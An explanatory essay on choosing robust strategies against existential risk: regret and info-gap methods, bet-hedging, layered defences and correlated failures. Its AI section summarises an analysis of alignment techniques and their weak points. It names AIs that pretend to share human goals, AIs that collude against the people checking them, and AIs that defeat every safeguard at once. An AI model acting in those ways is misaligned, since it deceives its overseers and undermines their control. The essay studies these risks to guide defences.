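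People also need to keep checking the argument for a strategy for as long as they rely on it. Ord and colleagues suggest that one team of experts should assess a risk while a second team tries to show that the danger is real, and that the two should take turns criticising each other's work. With a committed strategy, the second team would have to continue long after the founders had died, and somebody would have to keep records that its members could trust. The team would also need the power to stop the strategy if it found that the strategy was failing, but the founders of a committed strategy usually want nobody to have that power.

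## What makes a strategy robust against threats nobody has foreseen?

People who can't tell how likely a strategy is to succeed can still test whether it would do reasonably well under many different assumptions. Analysts have developed several ways to do this under deep uncertainty, a term *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) uses for situations in which people don't know, or can't agree on, how the world works, how probable the possibilities are, or how to value the outcomes. Long-term human survival fits this description well. Nobody has a reliable model of how a world government would work after four hundred years, forecasters' estimates of extinction risk differ several-fold, and some people would consider life without advanced technology a success while others would consider it a catastrophe.

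Uncertainty also comes in degrees, and *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes one influential scale. At the top, people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as with a fair die. Further down, they can list the outcomes but can't say how likely each one is. Near the bottom, they have little basis for even listing them, and at the very bottom they don't know that they are missing anything. The main methods start from a list or a model, so they suit the middle of the scale better than the bottom, where unforeseen threats fall.

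| Method | What people supply | What they get back |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | Strategies, scenarios and the result of each strategy in each scenario | The strategy that never falls very far short of the best one available |
| Robust decision making | Possible actions, uncertain factors, measures of success and a computer model linking them | A strategy that does fairly well in most futures, and a description of those in which it fails |
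| Info-gap analysis | A best-guess model and a minimum acceptable result | The largest error in the model that each strategy can tolerate |
| Robust satisficing | A range of scenarios or probabilities, and a standard for "good enough" | The strategy that meets the standard most widely |

### Choosing between two strategies

Suppose planners must choose between strategy A, which specialises in pandemics, and strategy B, which is more general. They expect one great disaster and estimate humanity's chance of surviving it under each strategy as follows.

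| | Pandemic | Nuclear war | Global crop failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival chance with A | 99% | 60% | 20% |
| Survival chance with B | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Regret with A | 0 points | 20 points | 50 points |
| Regret with B | 14 points | 0 points | 0 points |

If the planners think a pandemic is 90% likely and each of the other disasters 5% likely, A gives an overall survival chance of 93% and B gives 84%. If they think all three are equally likely, A gives 60% and B gives 78%.

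They don't need an exact forecast to choose. Let p be the probability of a pandemic. If crop failure accounts for all the remaining probability, A is better only when

14p > 50(1 − p),

which means that p must be above 78%. If nuclear war accounts for all of it, A is better when p is above 59%. So anyone who thinks a pandemic is more than 78% likely should choose A, and anyone who puts it below 59% should choose B, whatever they believe about the other two disasters.

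Equal weights are not a neutral choice for people who know nothing, because they depend on how someone writes the list. If the planners list ten kinds of pandemic separately, with the same survival chances for each, A's average rises to 89% and B's to 83%, so A ranks higher. Lenman found the same problem with the colours of a book.

One way to avoid probabilities is the maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald formulated in its modern form in 1945. It chooses the strategy with the best worst case, which here is B, with 70% against 20%. Minimax regret, which comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, works slightly differently. A strategy's regret in a scenario is the gap between its result and the best result any available strategy would have given:

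regret = best available result − this strategy's result.

The rule chooses the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. A's largest regret is 50 points and B's is 14, so the rule again chooses B. Adding another strategy couldn't reverse that ranking, because A's largest regret would still be at least 50 points and B's at most 30.

Other rankings are less stable. Suppose strategy C gives 99%, 70% and 58% in the three scenarios. Its largest regret is 12 points, so it narrowly beats B. Now someone proposes strategy D, which gives a 95% chance of surviving a crop failure but only 10% in the other two cases. C's largest regret jumps to 37 points and B's to 25, so the rule now ranks B above C, even though nobody would choose D and neither B nor C has changed.

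Savage himself pointed out other faults, which Lempert and colleagues summarise. One person's view counts as much as a view shared by a thousand, and a very improbable scenario can decide the result, so a single planner with a vivid imagination could control the choice.

### Testing a strategy in thousands of futures

Robust decision making uses computers to look for weaknesses in a strategy. Planners first list the actions they could take, the factors they can't control and how different people would measure success. A computer model then combines these into hundreds to millions of possible futures, and the planners search for those in which a promising strategy has high regret. They use what they find to improve the strategy and then search again. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, calls this a way to "stress test" strategies without first predicting the future. BSPS's *Institutional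 Decision-Making Heuristics* suggests that the analysis might show planners designing a flood wall shapes that nobody had considered.

In their main demonstration, Lempert and colleagues looked for ways to combine economic growth with a healthy environment over the twenty-first century. No fixed strategy did well in every future. The best strategy they found, "Safety Valve", set pollution targets but relaxed them if they proved too expensive. Its regret exceeded 2% in only 51 of the 2,278 futures sampled.

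Lempert and colleagues then worked out how likely those 51 futures would have to be before planners should prefer a stricter strategy. Each would have to be nearly ten times as likely as any future outside the group, which gives the 51 a combined probability of a little under a fifth. People who disagree about the exact probability can still agree on a strategy if they all put it below that threshold.

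Safety Valve did well by changing course when circumstances changed, which is a bad sign for strategies that commit to a fixed course. Lempert and colleagues consider changing course the most common way to achieve robustness. But it works only if people get some warning and survive long enough to act on it.

Safety Valve's worst future also shows a weakness in using regret to judge strategies. In that future, pollution caused waves of epidemics that devastated poorer countries. Even the best strategy in the model gave a dismal result, so a strategy can have zero regret in such a future and still end in disaster.

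### How wrong can the forecast be?

Info-gap analysis starts from the planners' best guess and measures how far it can be wrong before the result becomes unacceptable. *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (Ben-Haim, 2012) recommends it when nobody can put a limit on the error.

In the example, suppose the best guess is a 90% chance of a pandemic and 5% for each of the other disasters. The most harmful mistake would be to give too much probability to a pandemic and too little to a crop failure. If the planners have misplaced a share x of the probability in this way, the survival chances, in per cent, are

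A: 93.1 − 79x

B: 84 − 15x.

If they require a survival chance of at least 80%, A can tolerate an error of about 17 percentage points and B about 27, so B is more robust. If they require 90%, A can tolerate about 4 points, while B fails even if the forecast is perfect. A becomes more robust than B when the requirement exceeds about 82%.

Ben-Haim calls this "preference reversal" and thinks decisions should work this way, since the right choice depends on what people need. That makes sense for a company that only has to stay in business for another 40 years. It is harder to apply to human survival, because there is no obvious minimum chance of survival that people should accept. Planners who insist on 90% would end up with a strategy that fails if their forecast is even slightly wrong.

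*A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* argues that this method is just a simple case of Wald's maximin rule and that it is inherently local, examining the area around the best guess. If the guess is very poor, the truth may lie far outside that area. Ben-Haim replies that a strategy which can tolerate enormous errors deserves confidence even far from the guess. B meets that standard if planners will accept a 70% chance of survival, because it gives at least that much in all three scenarios. Ben-Haim's reply is little help to planners who require 80%, since they don't know whether their forecast is wrong by 10 points or by 60.

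Ben-Haim also argues that the more robust option is often more likely to succeed, even when nobody knows the probabilities. There is evidence that foraging animals and investors behave as if they followed info-gap strategies, and competition would tend to eliminate those that made bad bets. But animals and investors make such bets repeatedly, whereas humanity could not try again after losing one.

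### Good enough in most cases

The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean accepting a good enough result instead of looking for the best. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, recommend "robust satisficing", or choosing the option that will be good enough in the widest set of circumstances. If "good enough" is a 75% chance of survival, B succeeds in either a pandemic or a nuclear war, while A succeeds only in a pandemic.

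Mogensen and Thorstad worry that this rule implicitly reintroduces probabilities. To say that one set of circumstances is wider than another, people have to count or weigh the possibilities. With a standard of 90%, A succeeds in one scenario out of three, or in ten out of twelve if someone lists ten kinds of pandemic separately. Giving every scenario equal weight looks very much like treating them all as equally probable.

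Mogensen and Thorstad offer one possible solution, counting sets of probabilities instead of scenarios. Only one of the three disasters will happen, so weighing them against one another seems to mean guessing which it will be. But if the evidence is too poor for any single set of probabilities to be correct, weighing the sets would be more like counting votes in a committee than guessing which set is correct. This doesn't help people who believe a correct set exists but don't know what it is, which is how supporters of robust decision making often describe the problem.

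The comparison with voting also gives a reason to look for strategies that are good enough. In Mogensen and Thorstad's example, 60% of voters want to fight climate change with a tax and a subsidy, and 40% want only the tax. The combined policy wins, but if someone then offers two versions of it, its supporters may split evenly and the tax alone will win with 40%. That can't happen if people vote for every policy they find acceptable, since most supporters of one version would accept the other. Similarly, a strategy shouldn't lose merely because someone has divided it into variants.

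This works only if the standard for an acceptable result stays fixed. Supporters of robust decision making usually define an acceptable strategy as one with low regret, but regret changes when someone adds an option, as happened with strategy D. Mogensen and Thorstad also point out that runaway warming that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. A fixed standard is therefore better than regret for existential risk.

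None of these methods has a record of producing good results over centuries. Mogensen and Thorstad conclude that the case for robust satisficing has to rest mainly on whether its principles seem reasonable.

### Safety margins, barriers and diversity

Jebari, who proposed the underground refuges, begins with disasters that nobody has foreseen, which he calls "black swan extinction events." He thinks engineering is the best guide to them. He points out that engineers expect complicated systems to fail in ways they didn't predict, so they give up some performance to make failure less likely and less harmful.

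A safety factor can help protect against unforeseen threats. If calculations show that a bridge can hold 100 tons, its owners might allow only 50. That margin can keep the bridge standing despite faulty steel, a mistake in the calculations or a problem nobody thought of. Jebari regards the size and spread of the human population as a similar margin. A disaster that killed 99% of eight billion people would leave 80 million, probably scattered over several continents.

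Engineers also use several barriers, each of which should be enough by itself. They try to make the barriers independent and different in kind, so that whatever breaks one won't automatically break the next. Jebari's example is a medieval fortress with a moat, high walls, soldiers pouring boiling oil and a secret way out for the nobles. The escape route doesn't keep the enemy out, but it limits the damage once everything else has failed, as a refuge would for humanity.

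Jebari's last suggestion is diversity. Farmers prefer animals that grow quickly and produce tender meat, so the animals become very similar, and one new disease could kill most of them. A more varied herd costs more every year and may never seem worth the money. Jebari thinks human diversity may protect people in the same way, but that nobody can know beforehand which kind will matter. For example, people preparing for a pandemic might try to preserve many different immune systems and neglect differences that would help in another disaster.

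He goes further and says that any kind of diversity strengthens a system unless there is reason to think otherwise. There is such a reason whenever one group's mistake could kill everybody, as with the players in Eubanks's game. More varied crops and ways of life probably make the world safer, but more varied views about whether to release a deadly virus don't.

For *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty*, Gutfraind (2023) interviewed experts in counter-terrorism and electrical engineering and found that both groups relied on several layers of defence, robust design and the ability to recover from damage. Gutfraind also collected more than 110 strategies, each used in at least two fields. This suggests that the methods are useful against very different dangers, though nobody has tested them against human extinction.

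### Threats missing from the list

A strategy that does well in every listed scenario may still fail in one that nobody listed. B looks better than A in most of the comparisons above, but a fourth kind of disaster might kill everyone under B and hardly anyone under A.

Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that too narrow a range of scenarios is the main weakness of their method. They would rather include some impossible futures than leave out one that turns out to matter. They also asked experts to invent surprises that might defeat Safety Valve, such as a technological breakthrough, a global epidemic, and future generations who live in a virtual world and care about nothing that matters to people today. Safety Valve still did well in most of the futures tested, but the test included only surprises that the experts could think of and a simple computer model could represent.

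Another reply is that a strategy that copes with many known threats is also more likely to cope with unknown ones. Mogensen and Thorstad mention this argument but aren't sure whether to endorse it. It is reasonable when the unknown threat does familiar damage. A food reserve would help after any disaster that ruined harvests, whether the cause was an asteroid, a war or something nobody has imagined. Planners can therefore list the things people need, such as food, air and electricity, and ask what would happen if each were lost. This list is much shorter than a list of possible causes, but planning this way wouldn't protect against an enemy that looked for whatever people had left unprotected.

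### The cost of a margin

Preparing for unknown threats uses money and effort that could reduce known ones. With a 90% chance of a pandemic, choosing B over A lowers the overall chance of survival by 9 percentage points. A bridge limited to a tenth of its calculated load is very safe, but a city would need ten of them to carry the traffic of one bridge used at full load.

This objection is right whenever people have good reason to trust their forecast. In the example, nobody who is sure that a pandemic is more than 78% likely should choose B. The case for a margin depends on doubt about the forecast, and Jebari doesn't say how large a margin humanity should pay for. Some margins are relatively cheap. He mentions food stockpiles in many different places, which would help after several kinds of disaster. It makes sense to start with measures like these, which also help against known threats,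 before paying for protection that would be useful only in a disaster nobody can describe.

### When caution forbids everything

Strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid an activity that might cause a catastrophe until someone shows that it is safe. They have the same problem as Jonas's refusal to gamble with humanity's existence, since doing nothing can be a gamble too. Jebari warns that using geoengineering to reduce greenhouse gases could have disastrous results, because scientists don't fully understand the climate. But leaving the gases in the air might be disastrous as well. Applying the principle only to action would leave out the risk of inaction, but applying it to both would rule out both choices.

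A rule that Mogensen and Thorstad call "Conservative" leads to a similar dead end. It permits an option only if it is best under every set of probabilities the evidence allows. If the evidence puts the chance of a pandemic anywhere from 50% to 90%, option A is best at one end of the range and option B at the other, so the rule permits neither.

The maximin rule always permits at least one strategy, but a remote possibility can lead to an absurd choice. Suppose the planners add a bizarre disaster that humanity would have a 1% chance of surviving with A and no chance with B. Maximin now requires A because its worst case is better, even though B improves the chance of surviving a crop failure by 50 percentage points. Minimax regret still favors B, because its regret in the new disaster is only one point. Ben-Haim warns that worst-case analysis becomes uselessly conservative when it includes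 everything that the laws of science allow.

People can be cautious without becoming paralysed if they judge every option, including doing nothing, by the same standard and choose the one that does best. Ben-Haim quotes John Locke on the man who would "sit still and perish" because he had no wings. When two options look about equally dangerous, it makes sense to choose the one that is easier to reverse. A technology ban that expires after five years unless renewed is less of a gamble than a permanent one. But delay can be irreversible too. A telescope built fifty years from now can't warn people of an asteroid that arrives in forty.

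## Is a portfolio of strategies safer than a single one?

Even a robust strategy can turn out to be wrong, and people who rely on it alone then have no backup. They could instead divide their effort among several strategies, as investors do with a portfolio of shares. Some plants spread their risks similarly, and biologists have worked out when this helps.

### Why some seeds stay in the ground

Suppose a type of plant triples in number in wet years and dies in dry ones, and wet and dry years are equally likely. A lineage made up only of this type will last ten years only if all ten are wet, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Now suppose half of every plant's seeds grow into this type and the other half into a type that triples in dry years and dies in wet ones. Whatever the weather, half of the lineage dies and the other half triples, so it grows by 50% every year.

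After ten years, both lineages average about 58 times their original size. But the first has a 1 in 1,024 chance of growing 59,049-fold and otherwise dies out, while the second always grows about 58-fold.

The second lineage survives only because every plant produces both types of seed. If each type produced only its own kind, the first dry year would kill all the wet-weather plants and the first wet year would kill all the others. The chance of lasting ten years would then be 1 in 512. So the survivors of a disaster have to restore the variety that it destroyed. Human survivors might instead take their survival as proof that everyone should live as they do.

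Biologists call this kind of insurance bet-hedging. The classic model is Cohen's *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (1966), in which the seeds of an annual plant either germinate or lie dormant in the soil. Law and Xue (2023), in *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment*, give a simple version. Let p be the share of years that are good, Y the number of seeds a plant produces in a good year, and V the chance that a dormant seed survives until the next year. Plants that sprout in a bad year leave no seeds. The lineage grows fastest in the long run if the fraction of seeds that germinate each year is

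q = (pY − V) / (Y − V),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. When good years produce a great many seeds, q is close to p, so a plant in a place where 70% of years are good should have about 70% of its seeds germinate.

With Law and Xue's values of Y = 4 and V = 0.9, and good years half the time, the best fraction of seeds to germinate each year is about 35%. The population then doubles in a good year and shrinks to 58% of its size in a bad one, so one good year and one bad year together leave it 16% larger. If every seed germinated, average growth would be higher, but as Rees (1994) points out, the lineage would die out in the first year that reproduction failed. If no seed ever germinated, the lineage would also die out, but more slowly.

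*Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* describes delayed germination in plants as the classic example of bet-hedging, which earlier studies had clearly demonstrated in that desert. *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* finds that bet-hedging is most useful when the same conditions affect most of the population at once. If each plant experienced different conditions, some would succeed every year without it. The worst threats to humanity also affect everybody at the same time.

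However, the mix that grows fastest is not always the one most likely to survive. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations that each began with 100 individuals. The best way to divide offspring between a risky habitat and a safe one depended on how many generations ahead they looked. Among populations shrinking at the same long-run rate, those with more variable growth were more likely to still exist after 100 generations, because a lucky run of good years can keep a population going. Hedging is therefore good advice for a population that is doing reasonably well, but one already heading for extinction may have more to gain from a gamble.

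### Prevention, response and resilience

A human portfolio could combine different kinds of protection as well as different ways of life. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide protection against extinction into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive and recover if it does. Engineers call such an arrangement defence in depth, because a threat has to get past every layer to do its full harm. The probability of extinction from a particular threat is

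p = c × g × e,

where c is the chance that the threat gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past response, and e the chance that it then gets past resilience.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered virus will cause a catastrophe this century, a 20% chance that such a catastrophe would become global, and a 5% chance that a global one would kill everyone. The risk of extinction is the product of the three, 0.1%, and halving any of them reduces it to 0.05%. Cutting the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 5% therefore has the same benefit as cutting the chance that a global one kills everyone from 5% to 2.5%, although the first cut is twice as large in percentage points. Planners should therefore ask which number they can halve most cheaply.

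Sometimes one layer isn't worth funding. A large asteroid would damage the whole planet as soon as it hit, so g is close to one and very hard to reduce. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food production instead.

When all three layers can be improved, the best way to divide the money depends on how much there is. Suppose the first halving costs 1 billion dollars for c, 3 billion for g and 5 billion for e, and each later halving of the same factor costs twice as much as the one before. With 3 billion dollars, planners should spend everything on prevention, which halves c twice and cuts the risk to a quarter. With 15 billion, spending everything on prevention would cut the risk to a sixteenth, but halving c three times and g and e once each would cut it to a thirty-second.

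Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that spreading effort across the layers tends to be best "if and only if we can spend relatively much in total", so diversification is not always prudent. A small charity may do the most good by working on one layer, as long as others are working on the rest.

Their calculation leaves out how layers affect one another. Travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment, for example. One disaster can also disable a safeguard against another. In 1977 a terrorist attack at another airport forced planes to divert to Tenerife. The airport there became so congested that it could not keep taxiing planes off the runway used for take-off, and two airliners collided in the deadliest accident in aviation history.

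The formula allows for such links, because g and e are the chances of failure given that the earlier layers have failed. Estimating each layer's failure rate separately and then multiplying ignores these links. Suppose each layer fails 10% of the time when governments cooperate well and 50% of the time when they don't, and both situations are equally likely. Each layer then fails 30% of the time on average. The chance that all three fail is 6.3%, not the 2.7% found by multiplying the averages, because poor cooperation weakens all the layers at once. In this example, halving the chance of poor cooperation would roughly halve the total risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such conditions "underlying risk factors", and think it is an open question whether people should work on them or on specific threats.

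### When safeguards fail together

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety measures that each fail 10% of the time. All ten will fail together only once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but ten measures are no better than one if they always fail at the same time.

Most real cases lie between fully independent and fully shared failure. Suppose each measure still fails 10% of the time overall, but 1% of the time a single cause defeats all of them. Two measures then fail together 1.8% of the time and three 1.07% of the time. Ten fail together 1% of the time, a hundred million times as often as ten independent measures would. After the third, extra measures are almost useless, and the money would be better spent on preventing the shared cause.

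Sakharov (2026) argues in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* that even a small chance of one cause defeating two barriers can account for most of the remaining risk. The shared cause may be a mistaken assumption. In 2008 an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel, at a rate substantially greater than the worst case that an earlier safety analysis had considered credible. However many safeguards had been designed for that worst case, all of them could have been too weak at the same time.

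Even people who work separately tend to make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of a missile-defence program. Twenty-three of the programs passed more than 99.9% of a million tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, about ten times as often as expected by chance. For example, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student overlooked one of the two possible arrangements.

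The students' backgrounds don't explain the shared faults, which appeared in programs from both universities. The programmer with the most experience in real-time systems made several of the same mistakes as the others. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. If so, separate teams working on how to control a superintelligent AI might all overlook the same difficulty.

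*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by various AI systems in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Taking the majority answer of three programs still cut the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131. But if the programs had failed independently, the majority would have been wrong less than once in a million tests. Correlated safeguards can be well worth having, as long as nobody assumes they are as reliable as independent ones.

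Using several AI models may also become less helpful over time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research that found different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

Testing also cannot prove that safeguards are independent when the failure rates are extremely low. Butler and Finelli make this argument about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. Checking that ten measures fail together only once in ten billion trials would take tens of billions of trials.

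Intelligent opponents are a further problem, because they can look for a weakness that all the defences share. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023) recommends using many safety techniques on AI, but accepts that a powerful enough AI might break them all at once. The paper's main reply is that the AI wouldn't know exactly which defences people had prepared. That is reasonable for an isolated AI, but less so for one that helps write the software that the defences run on.

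A portfolio can also look more varied than it is. An underground refuge, a colony on the Moon and a network of Amish farms differ enough that at least one would probably survive an asteroid or a pandemic, but a hostile superintelligence might destroy all three.

### Seven techniques for aligning AI

Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses in seven techniques for aligning AI, which means making it behave as people intend. With human feedback, people rate the AI's answers, and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. With AI feedback, another AI does the rating, following written principles. In weak-to-strong training, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable AI. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes the patterns inside an AI that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard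 task into pieces that weaker AIs can solve, then trains a stronger AI on the combined result. "Scientist AI" is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals.

They then considered seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to accept the extra expense or the loss of performance.
- **Rapid progress:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
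- **Deception:** early in training, the AI learns to pretend that it shares people's goals.
- **Collusion:** AIs that are supposed to check one another cooperate against people.
- **Spreading misbehaviour:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes the AI behave badly in many other situations.
- **Hard-to-judge work:** checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
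- **Bad generalisation:** the AI behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai consider the technique vulnerable.

| Technique | Cost | Rapid progress | Deception | Collusion | Spreading misbehaviour | Hard-to-judge work | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
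| Weak-to-strong training | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the three easiest techniques to add to present methods, and they have nearly the same weaknesses. Adding weak-to-strong training to AI feedback would give no extra protection against the listed conditions, because both are vulnerable to the same six. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, bad generalisation. Dung and Mai consider them a promising pair, if researchers can make them work together.

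Six of the seven techniques share that last weakness, so it is a natural focus for research. Kutasov and colleagues studied it in Claude and found that better training reduced it considerably but did not eliminate it.

The table shows which conditions could defeat a technique, but not how likely they are to do so. A technique with five unlikely weaknesses may be safer than one with a single likely weakness, and two techniques that are both vulnerable to deception might miss different lies. Cost, unlike the other conditions, keeps people from using a technique at all, so developers may not use the safest designs when competition between them is fiercest.

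Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and their explanation doesn't always match their table. In the explanation, they write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, and that rapid progress is a weakness of Scientist AI. If this is right, both techniques are less distinctive than they appear in the table. The broader conclusion doesn't depend on this, because it is based mainly on the overlap between the techniques that require few extra resources.

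### The case for concentrating effort

Some strategies only work above a certain scale, so dividing resources among several can make them all fail. If a Martian city needs a million people to support itself, five cities of 200,000 would all fail if supplies from Earth stopped. Or suppose a project has a 50% chance of success with $10 billion and no chance with less. Splitting $10 billion between two such projects would leave both with no chance.

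Other strategies exclude one another. Humanity can't have a world government and also keep independent countries that could resist it. It also can't halt the development of advanced AI while racing to build a superintelligent guardian. Dung and Mai find a milder version of this problem among alignment techniques. Developers can easily add representation engineering and the three techniques that need few extra resources to their usual training process. But debate and iterated amplification assume that an AI acquires its abilities and values together, and it is uncertain whether Scientist AI could be combined with current methods. The combinations that seem most varied may therefore be the hardest to build.

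There may also be too little time to pursue several strategies at once. Suppose a new threat will arrive in twelve years, and each of two projects would take ten years with every available engineer working on it. If the engineers divide their time equally, both projects will take twenty years and neither will be ready in time. If they all work on one project first, it will be ready two years before the threat arrives.

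A desperate situation can justify a gamble, as it can for Okabe and colleagues' shrinking populations. If the risk stays at 1 in 6 per century, humanity has a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries. A bold strategy with a 30% chance of removing nearly all the risk would be better, even if it had a 70% chance of causing extinction. But if people could reduce the risk to 1% per century by ordinary means, they would have a 90% chance of surviving, and the gamble would lower it to about 30%. The case for gambling therefore depends on knowing how desperate the situation is, and Caplan's warning that people have often been too quick to think themselves doomed applies here too.

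These are good reasons to put most of the effort into one strategy, but weaker reasons to put all of it there. In Cohen's model, with the values that Law and Xue use, about 1.3% of seeds should stay dormant even if 99% of years are good. Only a plant that never faced a bad year should have all its seeds germinate. Dung and Mai similarly suggest keeping some alignment methods in reserve, in case the ones in use stop working.

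A reserve is only useful if it can grow after the main strategy fails. Dormant seeds can do this, and so could a small research team with enough time and money. But if a world government had disarmed and absorbed its rivals, they couldn't take over when it failed. The strategies that would benefit most from a reserve are often those whose supporters want to eliminate the alternatives.

### One success or one failure

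Whether many attempts are safer than one also depends on how their results combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two special cases. Under the "weakest-link" rule, the smallest contribution determines how much everyone benefits, as when a dyke protects a town only as well as its lowest section does. Under the "best-shot" rule, the largest contribution determines it, as when one laboratory invents a vaccine that the whole world can use.

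Refuges follow the best-shot rule, because humanity needs only one to survive. If ten refuges each have an independent 10% chance of outlasting a disaster, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. Laboratories that store a virus capable of killing everyone follow the weakest-link rule. If 100 of them each have an independent 1% chance of releasing it, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

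This problem remains even when everyone wants what is best for all. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a well-meaning group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best, because one overly optimistic member is enough. Suppose ten governments could each start a harmful scheme to cool the planet, and each has an independent 5% chance of mistaking it for a beneficial one. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 40%. A variety of opinions would help if the governments voted, but it is dangerous when any of them can act alone.

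The two rules also affect how willing people are to contribute. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that people would leave the work to others most often under the best-shot rule and least often under the weakest-link rule. Their experiments strongly confirmed this. Refuges might therefore go unbuilt because each country hopes another will build one. Laboratories have a better reason to contribute, since nobody else can make up for their mistakes. But a laboratory that can't afford safer equipment, or doesn't believe in the danger, will still be a weak link.

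Some strategies follow both rules at once. A superintelligent guardian might protect everyone if its developers succeed and kill everyone if they fail. Suppose humanity will die out unless at least one guardian project succeeds. Suppose also that each project has a 10% chance of succeeding, a 1% chance of killing everyone whatever the others achieve, and an 89% chance of doing nothing.

| Number of projects | At least one succeeds | None kills everyone | Humanity survives |
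|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 99% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 90% | 59% |
| 23 | 91% | 79% | 73% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 37% | 37% |

The chance of survival is highest with 23 projects and falls with more, because extra successes add almost nothing once one project has succeeded, but any failure would still kill everyone. If each project had a 5% chance of killing everyone, the best number would be ten, which would give humanity only a 40% chance of survival.

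Trying the projects one at a time and stopping after the first success would be safer than running them all at once. If each project had a 1% chance of disaster and time were unlimited, humanity's chance of survival would rise to 91%. But the developers would have to wait their turn, and any who thought the others were too slow or too careless could start early.

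## If no strategy is reliable, what is reducing existential risk worth?

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. He thought the second would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all future lives. Many people who put existential risk ahead of poverty or disease reason in the same way, and many of them also think the risk is high. These beliefs are in some tension, because if the risk is high and no strategy can reliably reduce it, the future Parfit wanted to protect is probably short, and extinction would prevent fewer lives.

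The philosopher David Thorstad turns this thought into a calculation in *High risk, low reward*.

### The Simple Model

Suppose that every century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v × (1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

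Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave all later risks as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. If humanity does survive, it gains this century plus the expected future after it, which together are worth v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The benefit of the cut is therefore

f × r × v/r = f × v.

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human survival, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, halving it is more likely to save humanity, but humanity also has a shorter expected future, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century.

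Reducing existential risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less if the risk is higher to begin with. A one-point reduction is worth a whole century if the risk starts at 1%, but only a twentieth of a century if it starts at 20%.

A century is still worth a lot, since with ten billion people alive at any time it contains a trillion years of human life. Thorstad disputes the stronger claim that the best ways of reducing existential risk have astronomical value, far beyond anything else people could do. In the Simple Model, cutting this century's risk by a trillionth is worth about one year of one person's life, and lifting several people out of poverty might well do more good.

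Committed strategies are meant to lower the risk in every century, which is worth more. If the fraction f applies for ever, the benefit is

f/(1 − f) × v/r.

If the risk is 20%, permanently cutting it by 10% is worth five-ninths of a century, cutting it by 90% is worth 45 centuries, and cutting it by 99% is worth 495 centuries. Most of such a strategy's value therefore depends on whether it removes the last few per cent of the risk, and that is also the hardest part to find evidence for.

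### If later centuries are worth more

Future centuries might hold more people, living longer and happier lives. Thorstad therefore lets value grow from one century to the next. The tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one with linear growth, a hundred times as much with quadratic growth, and a thousand times as much with cubic growth. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, as a multiple of the present century's value.

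| Growth in value | Risk of 20% per century | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million | 75 billion |

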